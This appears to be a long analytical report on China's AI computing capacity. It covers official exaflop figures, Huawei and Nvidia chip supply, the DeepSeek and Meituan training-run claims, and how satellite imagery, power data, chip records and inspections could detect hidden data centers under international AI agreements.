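| March 2025 | 748 | Industry ministry |
| June 2025 | 788 | Industry ministry |
| December 2025 | 1,590 | National Data Administration |
| March 2026 | 1,882 | Industry ministry |
| June 2026 | 2,185 | Industry ministry |
| June 2026 | 2,400 | National Institute of Data Development |
| July 2026 | over 2,450 | National Development and Reform Commission |

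The ministry's figure for China's AI compute rose eightfold in three months, from 90 exaflops at the end of 2024 (Chinese Academy of Engineering, 2025) to 748 in the first quarter of 2025 (Digital China Summit, 2025). This can't be real growth, because the increase equals 658,000 H100e, while Nvidia's H20 sales from February to April came to only about 60,000. The ministry must have changed its method, perhaps by switching from 32-bit to 16-bit operations, so the two figures don't give a valid growth rate.

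The increase in the second half of 2025 also looks too large. The Henan provincial government's *China's intelligent computing power to grow over 40% in 2025* (2025) gives 788 exaflops for June, so the total would have risen by about 800,000 H100e in six months. Half of Huawei's estimated output for the year and half of Epoch's estimate for smuggling add up to only about 500,000 H100e. H20s that companies bought in the spring and installed later could explain some of the difference.

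Some of it could also come from differences between agencies. Internet Info Agency (2026) quotes the head of the National Institute of Data Development, whose figure for June 2026 is 10% higher than the ministry's. That difference equals 215,000 H100e, almost half of ChinaTalk's estimate for all smuggling. The reform commission's July figure, reported in ServerNews' *Китай рассчитывает вчетверо увеличить вычислительные мощности для ИИ к 2030 году* (2026), seems to belong to the higher series. Another Xinhua dispatch labels the ministry's 2,185 exaflops as FP16, so numerical precision doesn't explain the June difference if the institute also uses FP16, as the National Data Administration does.

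### The "dark pool" of computing power

In April 2026 several news outlets reported that China might have thousands of times more computing power than previously thought. The Star's *China's dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026) compared the ministry's 1,882 exaflops with China's total on the Top500, a ranking of supercomputers. If the ministry's figure is 6,000 times higher, the Top500 total is about 0.3 exaflops.

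The two numbers measure different things. The Top500 uses a speed test at 64-bit precision, which scientific simulations often need. Xataka's *China acaba de situarse segunda en capacidad de computación inteligente* (2026) explains that 16-bit numbers are less precise but let AI systems do more operations with less memory. An H100's 16-bit rating is about 15 times its 64-bit rating, so if all the chips were H100s, precision alone would account for a factor of about 15.

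The remaining factor of about 400 comes mostly from differences in what each total includes. According to Chip.pl's *Chiny trzymały tę informację w tajemnicy* (2026), the ministry counts AI infrastructure in general, while the Top500 concentrates on traditional supercomputers. The Top500 also includes only machines that their owners submit, and many owners don't. Google's AI chips, for example, total roughly 5,000 exaflops at 16 bits, and hardly any of that is on the list.

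Inc. Russia, a business magazine, nevertheless argued that differences in measurement alone couldn't explain a gap of 6,000 times, and that the gap cast doubt on whether American sanctions were effective. But 1,882 exaflops is about 1.9 million H100e, close to what ChinaTalk estimated for the mainland the same month. The figure was also public, since a vice minister announced it at a government press conference, according to Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *China's Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (2026).

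### Why China's share is 5%, 10% or 14%

Published estimates of China's share of the world's AI compute range from just over 5% to about 14%, mainly because they measure different things. ChinaTalk's figures, combined with Epoch AI's estimate that the world had about 20 million H100e at the end of 2025, can roughly reproduce all of them.

| Published share | What it covers | ChinaTalk's figures for the same chips |
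|---|---|---|
| Just over 5% | Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips that Chinese companies bought legally | 1.16 million H100e, or 6% |
| About 10% | Chips located in China | 1.82 million H100e, or 9% |
| About 14% | Chips that Chinese companies can use, including rented ones | 2.8 million H100e, or 14% |

The middle row is the least exact match, because Epoch's 10% runs to June 2026 and may miss smuggled chips, which ChinaTalk's 9% includes.

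The 5% figure is the best measure of what Chinese companies openly own, while the 14% figure is closer to what they could use to develop AI. American customers could rent some of the same foreign chips, so everyone else could have access to more than the remaining 86%.

### How many chips Huawei makes

Any update to the total depends heavily on Huawei. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, or 880,000 H100 equivalents (H100e). That is less than 4% of the 23 million H100e Epoch expects from Nvidia, and only 6% if Huawei's output is at the top of Epoch's interval and Nvidia's is at the bottom.

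High-bandwidth memory limits Huawei's output, so Epoch estimated how many chips each source of memory could support. Half of the 1.5 million chips are a model that uses slower memory, which is easier to get. Another 430,000 depend on foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or smugglers brought in. Only 240,000 use high-bandwidth memory made in China.

Other analysts disagree about the number of chips. McGuire (2025), in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, assumes 400,000 chips for 2025 and a million for 2026 in his median case. His "very aggressive" case for 2025 is 800,000, the same as Epoch's central estimate. He also cites a SemiAnalysis estimate of 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips for 2025, far below the firm's other projection of 805,000.

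These differences matter more for China's total than for the comparison with Nvidia. If Huawei made 400,000 of its 910C chips in 2025, as McGuire assumes, ChinaTalk's total would fall by about 225,000 H100e, or 8%. McGuire and Epoch still agree that Huawei is far behind Nvidia. McGuire was arguing against the view that Huawei is becoming a serious competitor to Nvidia, a view he says partly drove the decision to allow H200 sales.

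### How the forecasts for 2026 are doing

The latest official figure is 2,592 exaflops at the end of September 2026, according to 24 Chasa's *Китай ще увеличи изчислителните си мощности за ИИ до 10 000 екзафлопса* (2026). That is about 2.6 million H100e, a million more than at the end of 2025. Supply estimates can account for most of the increase. Nine months of Huawei's expected output would provide 660,000 H100e, and Nvidia's licensed H200 sales through October would add about 129,000 if all the chips had reached the mainland. Smuggled chips and chips from other Chinese designers could plausibly make up the rest.

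The market research firm IDC and the server maker Inspur forecast 2,576.5 exaflops for 2026, according to Global Times. The official total passed that number three months before the end of the year, but IDC started from a lower figure for 2025, about 1,371 exaflops, so its forecast of 87.9% growth is a fairer test. Growth at that rate from the official 2025 figure would give about 2,990 exaflops in December, which China will almost exactly reach if growth in the fourth quarter matches the third.

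McGuire's scenario for H200 exports has turned out much less accurate. He considered what would happen if Nvidia sent China 3 million H200s in 2026, but sales revenue through October would correspond to at most 150,000 chips.

Corvino modelled twofold, fivefold and tenfold growth in the work of serving users during 2026. His method gives totals of about 5, 11 and 22 million H100e. He thought the highest was unlikely, and the chip supply now appears to rule out 11 million too. Demand may still have grown fivefold, because companies can use idle chips, run more efficient models or make customers wait. His method can't allow for this, since he assumes the same share of chips stays idle however much demand grows.

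IDC forecasts that China will have about 10,500 exaflops of AI compute in 2030, and a Chinese official cited by 24 Chasa expects nearly 10,000. To reach 10,000, China's AI compute would have to grow by about 37% a year from September 2026, much less than it grew in the past year. That total would equal about 10 million H100e, less than half of what Epoch expects Nvidia to produce in 2026 alone.

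## From a site's capacity to a training run: the DeepSeek and Meituan claims

To estimate how large a model someone in a country could train, analysts usually start from a single site rather than a national total like ChinaTalk's 2.8 million H100e. A training run uses only the chips that one developer can connect and reserve for weeks or months.

### The largest run Horinger could support

Analysts measure the size of a run by the number of operations the chips perform:

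operations = number of chips × rated speed × share of that speed achieved × time

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's Horinger campus, with 81,000 H100e, has a rated speed of 1.6 × 10²⁰ 8-bit operations per second. If its chips achieved 35% of that speed for 90 days, they would perform about 4.4 × 10²⁶ operations. The chips run at half the speed with 16-bit numbers, so the total would be 2.2 × 10²⁶.

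The 16-bit figure is the better one for Horinger. DeepSeek trains its models in an 8-bit format called FP8, but Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, notes that Huawei's Ascend 910C doesn't support FP8 natively.

Even 35% is generous. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes 15–35% for Nvidia's H800, and Huawei has reported 30% for a run on about 6,000 of its own chips. Cunningham also assumes that large Huawei clusters make progress only 40–75% of the time, because of failures, restarts and network delays. Under his assumptions, Horinger would perform 0.7–1.4 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days.

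Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, had the largest training run with a published estimate. Epoch AI puts that run at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, more than twice Horinger's 16-bit ceiling. Epoch also finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year. On that trend, the largest runs of mid-2026 would use around 2.5 × 10²⁷ operations, or eleven times the ceiling.

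### Why real runs are smaller

The calculation assumes that one developer has the whole campus for three months. By Epoch's dates, Horinger reached 81,000 H100e only on 18 August 2026, so no model released before mid-November could have been trained on the full campus for 90 days. Huawei also rents out computing power, and several customers may share the site.

Most developers also need many of their chips to serve users. Even the chips they keep for research and development (R&D) mostly run experiments, produce training data or train models that are never released. The table shows how four companies divided their spending on compute.

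| Company | R&D share of compute spending | Final training runs' share of R&D compute |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | About half (2025) | 9.6% (2024) |
| Anthropic | At least 66% (first half of 2026) | Not disclosed |
| MiniMax | 79% (first nine months of 2025) | 22.6% |
| Z.AI | 95% (first half of 2025) | 12.3% |

The final-run shares are Denain and Wu's estimates. OpenAI's R&D share comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), and Anthropic's from Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. The R&D shares for Z.AI and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, are derived from figures Epoch AI took from the companies' Hong Kong listing documents. Z.AI served few customers at the time, so its R&D share has probably fallen since.

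Multiplying the two columns gives the share of all compute spending that went to final runs, about 18% for MiniMax and 12% for Z.AI. If a developer that divided its compute spending similarly used all of Horinger for a year at 30% of its rated speed, its final runs would total roughly 0.9 to 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations, probably spread over several models. The total could be somewhat higher, because final runs tend to keep chips busier than experiments do.

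Huawei's chips lose more of their rated speed in large clusters than on their own. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) cites a DeepSeek test in which the 910C reached about 60% of an H100's performance, or roughly 80% of its own rating. It also reports that developers find Huawei's software unstable and poorly documented. Nvidia's B300 is rated at 3.3 times the speed of a 910C at 16 bits, but Cunningham's model puts the gap at eight to ten times for training in a large cluster. If he is right, an H100e of Huawei chips is worth less than half an H100e of the newest Nvidia chips for a big training run.

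### DeepSeek's 16,000 chips

In July 2026 a transcript circulated online of a meeting in which DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, answered potential investors' questions for nearly four hours. DeepSeek has not confirmed the transcript, according to *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's surprising philosophy revealed in leak* (Feng, 2026). Cunningham cites a Bloomberg report that DeepSeek then paused its fundraising and that Liang was frustrated by the leak, which suggests that at least some of the transcript is genuine.

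According to the transcript, Huawei had allocated DeepSeek about 16,000 accelerators, which Liang considered equal to 4,000 of Nvidia's B series. Cunningham calculates what they could do if they were 910Cs, but OKdiario's *DeepSeek pone cifras a la brecha tecnológica con EEUU* points out that Liang didn't name the model. Liang used the same four-to-one ratio for the newer Ascend 950, so the chips may well be 950s. The uncertainty changes the total only modestly. At Epoch's conversion rates, 16,000 chips would be about 12,000 H100e if they were 910Cs and 8,000 if they were 950DTs, while 4,000 B200s would be 10,000.

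Liang also said that DeepSeek had the equivalent of about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-generation chips. If those count as H100s, the company had around 30,000 H100e in all. Epoch estimates that OpenAI was using 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025, nearly 60 times as many.

DeepSeek released a preview of its V4 model in April 2026, and Reuters later reported that some of the training had run on Huawei chips. "Training" here could mean pre-training, in which a model learns from trillions of tokens, or post-training, in which the developer refines the model, often by having it generate many answers and rewarding the good ones.

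Sixteen thousand 910Cs could have pre-trained a sizeable model. With Cunningham's assumptions about speed and interruptions, they would perform between 1.1 and 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days. But if the chips were 950s, DeepSeek would hardly have had time to pre-train a model on them before April, because Huawei did not plan to release the first 950s until early 2026. The Standard's *DeepSeek to use more domestic chips like Huawei for AI training* reported in September that Liang still described training on Chinese chips as a strategic bet, and that Huawei was expected to deliver chips for it in late 2026 or early 2027. DeepSeek therefore most likely pre-trained V4 on Nvidia chips.

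Serving customers could also have taken up the Huawei chips' capacity. Cunningham estimates that DeepSeek's business customers use 3–10 trillion tokens a day. The 16,000 chips could realistically process 11–17 trillion a day with the smaller version of V4, but only 3.1–4.8 trillion with the larger one. If most customers chose the larger version, there might be no chips left for training.

The claim that Huawei chips were used for some post-training is easier to believe, since post-training resembles serving and doesn't need the whole fleet. James (2026), in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*, reports that another team post-trained the model with 1,000 910Cs. That result comes from the Shenzhen government and is not evidence of what DeepSeek did.

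Liang also gave an estimate for a much larger model. GameStar's *»Nvidia schaufelt sich sein eigenes Grab«* reports his view that training a model with 800 billion active parameters (those it uses for each token) would take about 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300s or 200,000 Huawei 950s, not counting research. He gave neither the amount of data nor the time. For large models, analysts usually estimate:

training operations = 6 × active parameters × training tokens

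Training Liang's model on 50 trillion tokens would take 2.4 × 10²⁶ operations. Fifty thousand GB300s running at 30% of their 16-bit speed would finish in about 74 days, so his figure is reasonable for Nvidia chips. The Huawei figure looks too low because Cunningham's four-to-one ratio is for serving models, not training them.

### Meituan's 50,000 accelerators

On 30 June 2026 Meituan, a food delivery company, released LongCat-2.0, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters. The company said it had trained the model on 50,000 Chinese-made chips but didn't name the chipmaker, according to Reuters' *China's Meituan says new AI model trained on domestic chips*.

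Meituan's technical disclosures suggest that it used Huawei chips. 杨 (2026) writes in *训练全程由国产芯片完成，美团万亿级参数大模型 LongCat-2.0 发布* that Meituan's engineers had to handle errors in HCCL, the library that Huawei's AI chips use to communicate. Meituan also said that each accelerator had less memory than an H800, which has 80 GB. Cunningham concludes that the accelerators were probably 910B-class chips with 64 GB, since the 910C has 128 GB.

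Meituan may instead have used Huawei's 910C, which combines two 910B-class processors, and counted each half as an accelerator. It grouped its chips into units of up to 48 machines. At eight chips per machine, that makes 384 chips, the same number as in Huawei's CloudMatrix system, which uses the 910C. Meituan would then have had 25,000 910Cs. The rated compute would be about 19,000 H100e either way.

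The size of the run is easier to estimate than the type of chip. Meituan's page for the model, *LongCat-2.0*, gives about 48 billion active parameters and more than 35 trillion training tokens. These figures imply about 1.0 × 10²⁵ operations, a fiftieth of Grok 4's total. Cunningham estimates that the run would take 1.7 million accelerator-days, or about 33 days on 50,000 chips.

Another of Meituan's figures supports this. 杨 reports that the cluster processed more than a trillion tokens a day once it was running steadily, so 35 trillion tokens would take at most 35 days. Each of the 50,000 chips would have needed to perform about 67 trillion operations per second, or 18% of the 910B's rating. That speed is believable, but it doesn't confirm the number of chips, because 30,000 chips running at 30% of their rating would process just as many tokens.

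Meituan states on the model's page that pre-training took "millions of accelerator-hours", which seems too low. Even with ten million hours, each 910B would have had to run at about 74% of its rated speed, far above the 30% that Huawei has reported. Meituan probably meant millions of accelerator-days, or tens of millions of hours.

The chip supply was large enough. Huawei reportedly made 200,000 910Bs in 2024, according to Blablová and Rahman, so Meituan would have needed a quarter of one year's production. The scale is more surprising because, as of July 2025, every training run Huawei had disclosed used only several thousand of its chips. But Meituan had experience with large clusters. Its *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025) describes training an earlier model on more than 20 trillion tokens in 30 days, with the system available 98.48% of the time.

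Meituan's claim is plausible, and the part about the run's size is probably true. But all the evidence comes from Meituan, which hasn't published how long the run took or the share of rated speed it achieved.

### What outsiders could have known beforehand

An analyst with satellite images would probably not have noticed either cluster. Cunningham estimates that DeepSeek's 16,000 chips draw about 23 MW. If their overheads were the same as a Blackwell cabinet's, 50,000 910Bs would need about 35 MW, less than the first building at Horinger. Even an analyst who found the right building would not have known whose model was running there.

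Customs data would have missed chips made and used in China. Imported memory might appear in the statistics, but without the name of the developer whose chips it went into.

DeepSeek is a private company and doesn't publish accounts. Meituan is listed in Hong Kong, so an investor could have looked for the purchase in its accounts. Blablová and Rahman put the price of a 910B at about $16,000, so 50,000 would cost around $800 million, not counting the servers. An unexplained rise in the reported value of Meituan's equipment would have been a useful clue. If Meituan had rented the chips, the cost would have been spread over several years and much harder to notice.

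The best advance evidence was in the documentation for Meituan's earlier model. In September 2025, *LongCat Flash Chat* described a design for training on "tens of thousands accelerators". 王 reports in *美团开源万亿参数大模型 LongCat-2.0，五万卡国产算力全流程训练* that the company had been adapting its work to Chinese chips since 2023. An analyst who followed Meituan's engineers could have expected a large run on Chinese chips, though not its date or exact size.

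### Telling training from serving

At Horinger, moving fans and water vapour show that a building is running, but not whether its chips are training a model or answering users, because both give off the same kind of heat.

Power draw might differ between training a model and serving users. During pre-training, thousands of chips calculate at the same time and then wait while they exchange results, so a site's power demand can rise and fall sharply within seconds. It can also drop sharply when the run stops to save its progress or recover from a failure. Power demand from serving users changes more gradually and usually falls at night.

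An analyst would need power readings from the site's own connection to see these patterns, ideally taken several times a second. Satellites pass too rarely, and the cooling water evens out rapid changes in heat. Batteries can smooth the site's demand on the grid, and a developer may fill quiet hours with other work. It is unclear whether anyone has identified a training run from outside a site.

Post-training is even harder to distinguish from serving, because much of it consists of generating answers on many independent copies of a model, which is almost the same work. Huawei's linked systems of 384 chips suit both training and serving, so the type of equipment is not decisive either.

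### Training across several sites

If a developer can train one model at several sites, the capacity of the largest site no longer limits the size of a training run. Epoch estimates that Horinger and the VNET campus in Ulanqab together have 204,000 H100e, mostly in 910Cs. Running at 35% of their 16-bit speed, the two sites' chips could perform about 5.5 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, slightly more than Grok 4's training needed.

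The connection between the sites is the main difficulty. Sending one 16-bit value for each parameter of a 1.6-trillion-parameter model transfers 3.2 terabytes, which takes about 43 minutes at 10 gigabits per second and less than three seconds at 10 terabits per second. A developer without the faster line could let each site train for longer between exchanges, though the model might then learn less from the same amount of computing. Post-training is much easier to divide between sites, because the copies of the model that generate answers rarely need to communicate.

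An analyst should therefore treat a one-site figure as the ceiling for that site, not for the country. But adding up every site would be a much worse error, because the total would overstate the computing power available to a single training run. Blablová and Rahman calculate that the chips Huawei planned to make in 2025 could in theory perform 10²⁸ operations a year, a thousand times what LongCat-2.0 needed. In practice, dozens of developers share those chips and use many of them to run models rather than train them. Chips from different makers also use different software and links, and Cunningham finds little public evidence that anyone has trained a single model across several makers' chips.

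### How well compute predicts the best models

Compute only loosely predicts how good a model will be. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that Grok 4 wasn't judged markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5, although xAI had pre-trained it on more data than any other model to date.

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 shows how far a model can get with less compute. Cunningham estimates its pre-training at 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations, about a twentieth of Grok 4's total. Moonshot hasn't disclosed how much data it used, so he assumes the same amount as for LongCat-2.0. Even with three times as much data, K3 would have needed only about a seventh of Grok 4's compute. Western commentators describe K3 as frontier-class, though on Cunningham's estimate it should perform like a leading model from the second half of 2023 if compute alone determined quality and frontier runs grew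 fivefold a year.

K3 uses only a small part of its 2.8 trillion parameters for each token, which saves a lot of computation. Developers that follow the leaders can also skip many experiments because they already know which ideas worked, and they can train on other models' answers. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's allegation that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude for such training. Some of the compute behind a Chinese model may therefore have been American, and a count of chips in China would not include it.

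A shortage of compute still holds developers back. Liang reportedly told investors that computing power, not talent, was the main gap with the United States. Cunningham writes that DeepSeek and Moonshot still appear to reserve Nvidia chips for their most important training runs. He estimates that 50,000 to 100,000 Ascend 950-class chips, available for much of a year, could support the development of a model like K3. Epoch expects Horinger's Building 6 to have 76,000 Ascend 950DTs in 2028, which would be enough by that estimate. But frontier models will probably be well beyond K3 by then.

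## How small or hidden a site can be before it is missed

The owners of the Abilene, Horinger and Ajman sites don't seem to have tried to hide them. A government that broke an agreement to limit AI training would have good reason to hide its sites. Researchers who study verification, or how parties to such an agreement could check on one another, have therefore asked how small a site can be before outside monitoring misses it.

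### What is visible at each size

The cooling equipment that makes a site recognisable from above depends on the site's size. The table mostly follows *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026).

| AI compute | Power | Visible equipment | What else looks similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100e | About 130 MW | Large cooling plant, substation, transmission lines | Heavy industry, such as aluminium smelters |
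| 10,000 H100e | About 10 MW | Cooling towers or a large chiller plant | Very large commercial buildings |
| 1,000 H100e | About 1 MW | A few air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets, cold stores |
| 100 H100e | About 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 43% of American commercial buildings |

Detectability falls most between 10 MW and 1 MW. Cooling towers make economic sense only above 5 to 10 MW. In the United States, 3% of commercial buildings of up to about 18,500 square metres have one, compared with 43% of larger buildings. Ten thousand H100s fit into about 2,000 square metres, and an analyst might well notice an array of big towers beside such a small building, whereas a few chillers would look normal.

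Koopmanschap and Barten's detection limit of about 10 MW is based on a test by Joshua Clymer, who built a program that recognises data centers. The program found every site above 10 MW in his sample and missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW. Because the sample had no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, the test can't show where in that range the program starts to fail. Scoring such a program also requires sites whose locations are already known, so the test measures how well it recognises a data center, not how well it would find a hidden one.

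The limit is on a site's power, so the amount of AI compute that could go unnoticed depends on its chips' performance per watt. At the ratios used for Horinger, 10 MW can run about 2,100 H100e of compute with H20s, 4,800 with Huawei's chips or 12,000 with B200s. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, cite an estimate that chips' performance per watt grows about 1.6-fold a year. At that rate, a site just under the limit could hold about four times as much compute after three years.

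A determined analyst might detect a 10 MW site, but public databases can't be relied on to include it, and public monitoring misses much larger sites. Epoch AI's coverage is patchy below about 100 MW. Meituan's LongCat-2.0 cluster would have needed about 35 MW, and outsiders seem to have learned of it only from the company.

### How many candidates an analyst would have to rule out

In 2023, Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim estimated that the world had 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 MW, with 70% confidence, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW, according to Koopmanschap and Barten.

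If an analyst could check one site per working day, checking the data centers above 10 MW would take 1.5 to 6 years. A team of ten could finish in two to seven months. The full list down to 0.1 MW would take the same team 4.5 to 14 years, and by then it would be badly out of date.

Even the shorter list is probably incomplete, because Pilz and Heim's count likely missed many Chinese data centers and many that companies run for themselves, and it predates most of the boom in AI data center construction. An analyst also can't simply subtract the sites in Epoch AI's database, because that database mostly leaves out older data centers.

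Someone hiding a data center would not label it as one, so an analyst would have to consider other kinds of buildings too. Power use alone would not rule out many of them. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, an average of 75 MW each. Paper mills, chip factories and chemical plants also draw large amounts of power around the clock. For a site drawing 0.1 MW, the candidates would include millions of American businesses.

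Analysts may need to recheck sites they have correctly ruled out, because a conventional data center can later switch to AI. According to GlobeSt, Meta's Prometheus began as a conventional data center in 2017 and switched to AI in early 2025. GlobeSt expected its power to rise from 319 MW to more than 1,360 MW by late 2026.

### Whether a large site can stay secret

Epoch AI considers gigawatt sites very hard to hide. About 3,000 people were working at the Abilene site in July 2025. Construction crews this large come from several organisations, so vetting everyone would be difficult. The cooling equipment is also easy to see from above. Epoch therefore thinks comparisons between AI development and the secret Manhattan Project are misleading.

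The part about cooling has exceptions, since Amazon's standard data centers have no obvious fans outside. But thousands of people build those too.

Scher and Thiergart worry about much smaller sites. They think a state that already had the chips could probably hide a cluster of 5,000, which would draw about 6 MW, as much power as 5,500 American homes. If developers learn to train one model across distant sites, 20 such clusters could do the work of one site with 100,000 chips. Scher and Thiergart think a government set on breaking an agreement would accept a 30% higher cost. Some sites might also generate their own power, so the electricity company would have no record of it.

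Koopmanschap and Barten think that a site of 100,000 H100e would be difficult to conceal, but that analysts can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e with full confidence.

These views conflict less than they seem to, because they concern sites of very different sizes: a gigawatt is more than 160 times 6 MW. The size that matters depends on why someone is looking. In late 2025 Epoch projected that the largest training run two years later would need about 2.5 million H100e. A government that wanted to match this secretly with clusters of 5,000 H100e would need 500 clusters, and outsiders would very likely notice some. A detection limit of 10 MW is therefore low enough for judging whether a rival is keeping up with the best developers.

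A strict agreement would have to cover sites far smaller than satellites can detect. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose banning training runs above 10²⁴ operations, about a tenth of what LongCat-2.0 needed. They calculate that 1,000 H100e would reach that total in 12 days and 100 H100e in about four months. Their draft would require monitoring of any cluster with more than 16 H100e, and no satellite could find a cluster near that size.

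Splitting the chips among many sites also gives analysts more chances to find one. If they had a 10% chance of finding each of 20 sites, and the chances were independent, they would find at least one 88% of the time. Finding one could be enough to expose a violation, but on average they would find only two of the 20, so they would badly underestimate the violation's size. The chances probably aren't independent, since a method that fails at one site may fail at all of them for the same reason.

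Analysts often have their best chance of detecting a hidden data center while it is being built. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) conclude in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* that this is true even on the seabed. A seabed site needs pressure vessels from specialised yards and power cables that perhaps 20 to 30 ships in the world can lay, and analysts can track those ships. Teague and colleagues consider an underwater site less likely than a hidden one on land. On land, an analyst who becomes suspicious of a building can check archived satellite images to see how it was built.

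A large cluster also needs people after it opens. Teague and colleagues cite Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, which was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. Staff do many common repairs by hand. Epoch's point that many people would know about a large site therefore also applies to smaller sites, though far fewer people would know.

### What the methods add to one another

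Scher and colleagues rate how useful each method would be for checking on another country. The table shows their ratings by cluster size, measured in H100e.

| Method | 100,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite and aerial images | Very | Very | Somewhat | Not rated useful |
| Power monitoring | Very | Very | Not rated useful | Not rated useful |
| Chip supply records | Very | Very | Very | Very |
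| Inspections | Very | Very | Very | Very |
| Whistleblowers | Very | Very | Very | Very |
| Interviews and human intelligence | Somewhat | Somewhat | Somewhat | Somewhat |
| Black market monitoring | Not rated useful | Very | Very | Very |

These ratings are the researchers' judgments rather than test results, and some are debatable. For example, they rate power monitoring "very useful" for checking on a foreign country's 10 MW sites but only "somewhat useful" for a government looking for such sites at home. Yet that government would have much better access to electricity records. Koopmanschap and Barten are less optimistic about power data at 10 MW because so many other customers draw as much.

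Combining images with power records should still help. If analysts missed 40% of hidden sites using images and 50% using power records, they would miss only 20% using both, provided the misses were unrelated. Koopmanschap and Barten treat the misses as independent, since a building that looks ordinary may still use an unusual amount of power. That is true for sites of a given size, but both methods get weaker as sites shrink, so combining them helps least with the small sites that analysts most need help finding.

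In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) give satellite images and public documents only a supporting role. Three of their six main methods rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. The other three use security features in the chips, devices that read the traffic between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. Images can still help indirectly, because an owner who goes to unusual lengths to avoid satellites has to hire more people, any of whom might reveal the site.

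Baker and colleagues think that each of the six methods could eventually verify compliance on its own. But they say that the technical methods can probably be evaded until engineers make substantial progress, and that much of the equipment doesn't exist yet. The methods that rely on people are available now, but the researchers say it's unclear how well they work, because that depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4 and Google named 1,254 for Gemini, though those numbers may fall if AI systems take over more of the research. The study is a working paper that draws on 18 expert interviews and hasn't been peer reviewed.

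Supply records look most promising in these papers because they work for sites of any size. Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 factories that make the most advanced AI chips. Far more buildings could hold those chips. Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch's sales data to estimate how much could be hidden. Of 20.2 million chips, apparently counted in H100e, Epoch traced 15.7 million to the companies that owned them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that researchers could trace much of the remaining 4.5 million, leaving about a million, which would be enough for 100 sites of 10,000 H100e each.

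They treat the million as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster, but a hidden cluster could be larger. A chip with a known buyer can still end up somewhere else, and Epoch's median estimate of smuggling alone is 660,000 H100e. Records from Nvidia and its suppliers would also leave out chips that Huawei has made in China, so a complete count would need the Chinese government's cooperation.

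### What inspections and chip records would settle

Inspectors on site can answer questions in an afternoon that images leave open. Scher and colleagues note that a data center is unmistakable from the inside. At Horinger, inspectors could read the model numbers on the chips, which would remove the fivefold uncertainty that comes from not knowing the chip type. They could also see how many racks are empty and whether Building 5 was in use or still in testing.

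Inspectors need to know where to go, which is why Baker and colleagues count inspections among the supporting methods. A visit that finds no chips in one building gives no information about other buildings. Inspecting every large data center would be intrusive because some run classified government networks. Scher and Thiergart also cite an estimate that more than 80% of data center power goes to work other than AI, so most visits would find nothing relevant.

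Chip records would limit the size of any hidden site, though they wouldn't show where it was. Suppose the factories reported every chip they made and inspectors had found all but 5,000 of them. No hidden site could then hold more than 5,000 chips. Searching buildings can't set such a limit, because there might always be another building to search. If every new chip also went straight to a monitored site, governments would have to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began.

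404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch's warning that even a perfect analysis of a data center might not reveal who uses its chips.

### Bluffing, and the effects of publishing the methods

Owners can also pretend to have more computing power than they do. GlobeSt mentions "phantom data centers", projects for which developers request electricity without firm plans to build. A government might want its rivals to overestimate its computing power.

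An exaggerated claim about a site is usually easier to expose than a hidden site, because the owner has disclosed the location. At Ajman, a few images showed that Khazna had reported steelwork before it was in place. A finished but half-empty hall is much harder to expose, because its cooling equipment is real and the owner may not have said anything false.

Published methods could help owners mislead analysts into overestimating or underestimating their computing power. Baker and colleagues, writing about verification in general, note that publishing a method lets others test it and can help both sides trust it, but also lets the people under observation look for ways around it. Baker and colleagues suggest publishing some details and keeping others confidential, so that owners can never be sure they have found a way around everything. This argument is reasonable, but they offer no evidence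 of how owners respond.

It is unclear whether any owner has changed a data center because of what analysts published. An unusual design is weak evidence of this because it often has an ordinary explanation, as with the Emirates' indoor substations.

Epoch's openness has already had benefits. Koopmanschap and Barten could estimate how many chips might be hidden only because Epoch publishes its data. Outsiders can also see that Epoch halved its compute estimate for Wuhu, and why. If Epoch had kept its methods private, an error that large might have lasted much longer.

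Publishing the methods behind these estimates probably puts documents at greater risk than satellite images. A government that learns which tenders and approvals foreign analysts read can take the database offline in a day, but replacing the cooling system that satellites see at a working campus would be slow and expensive.
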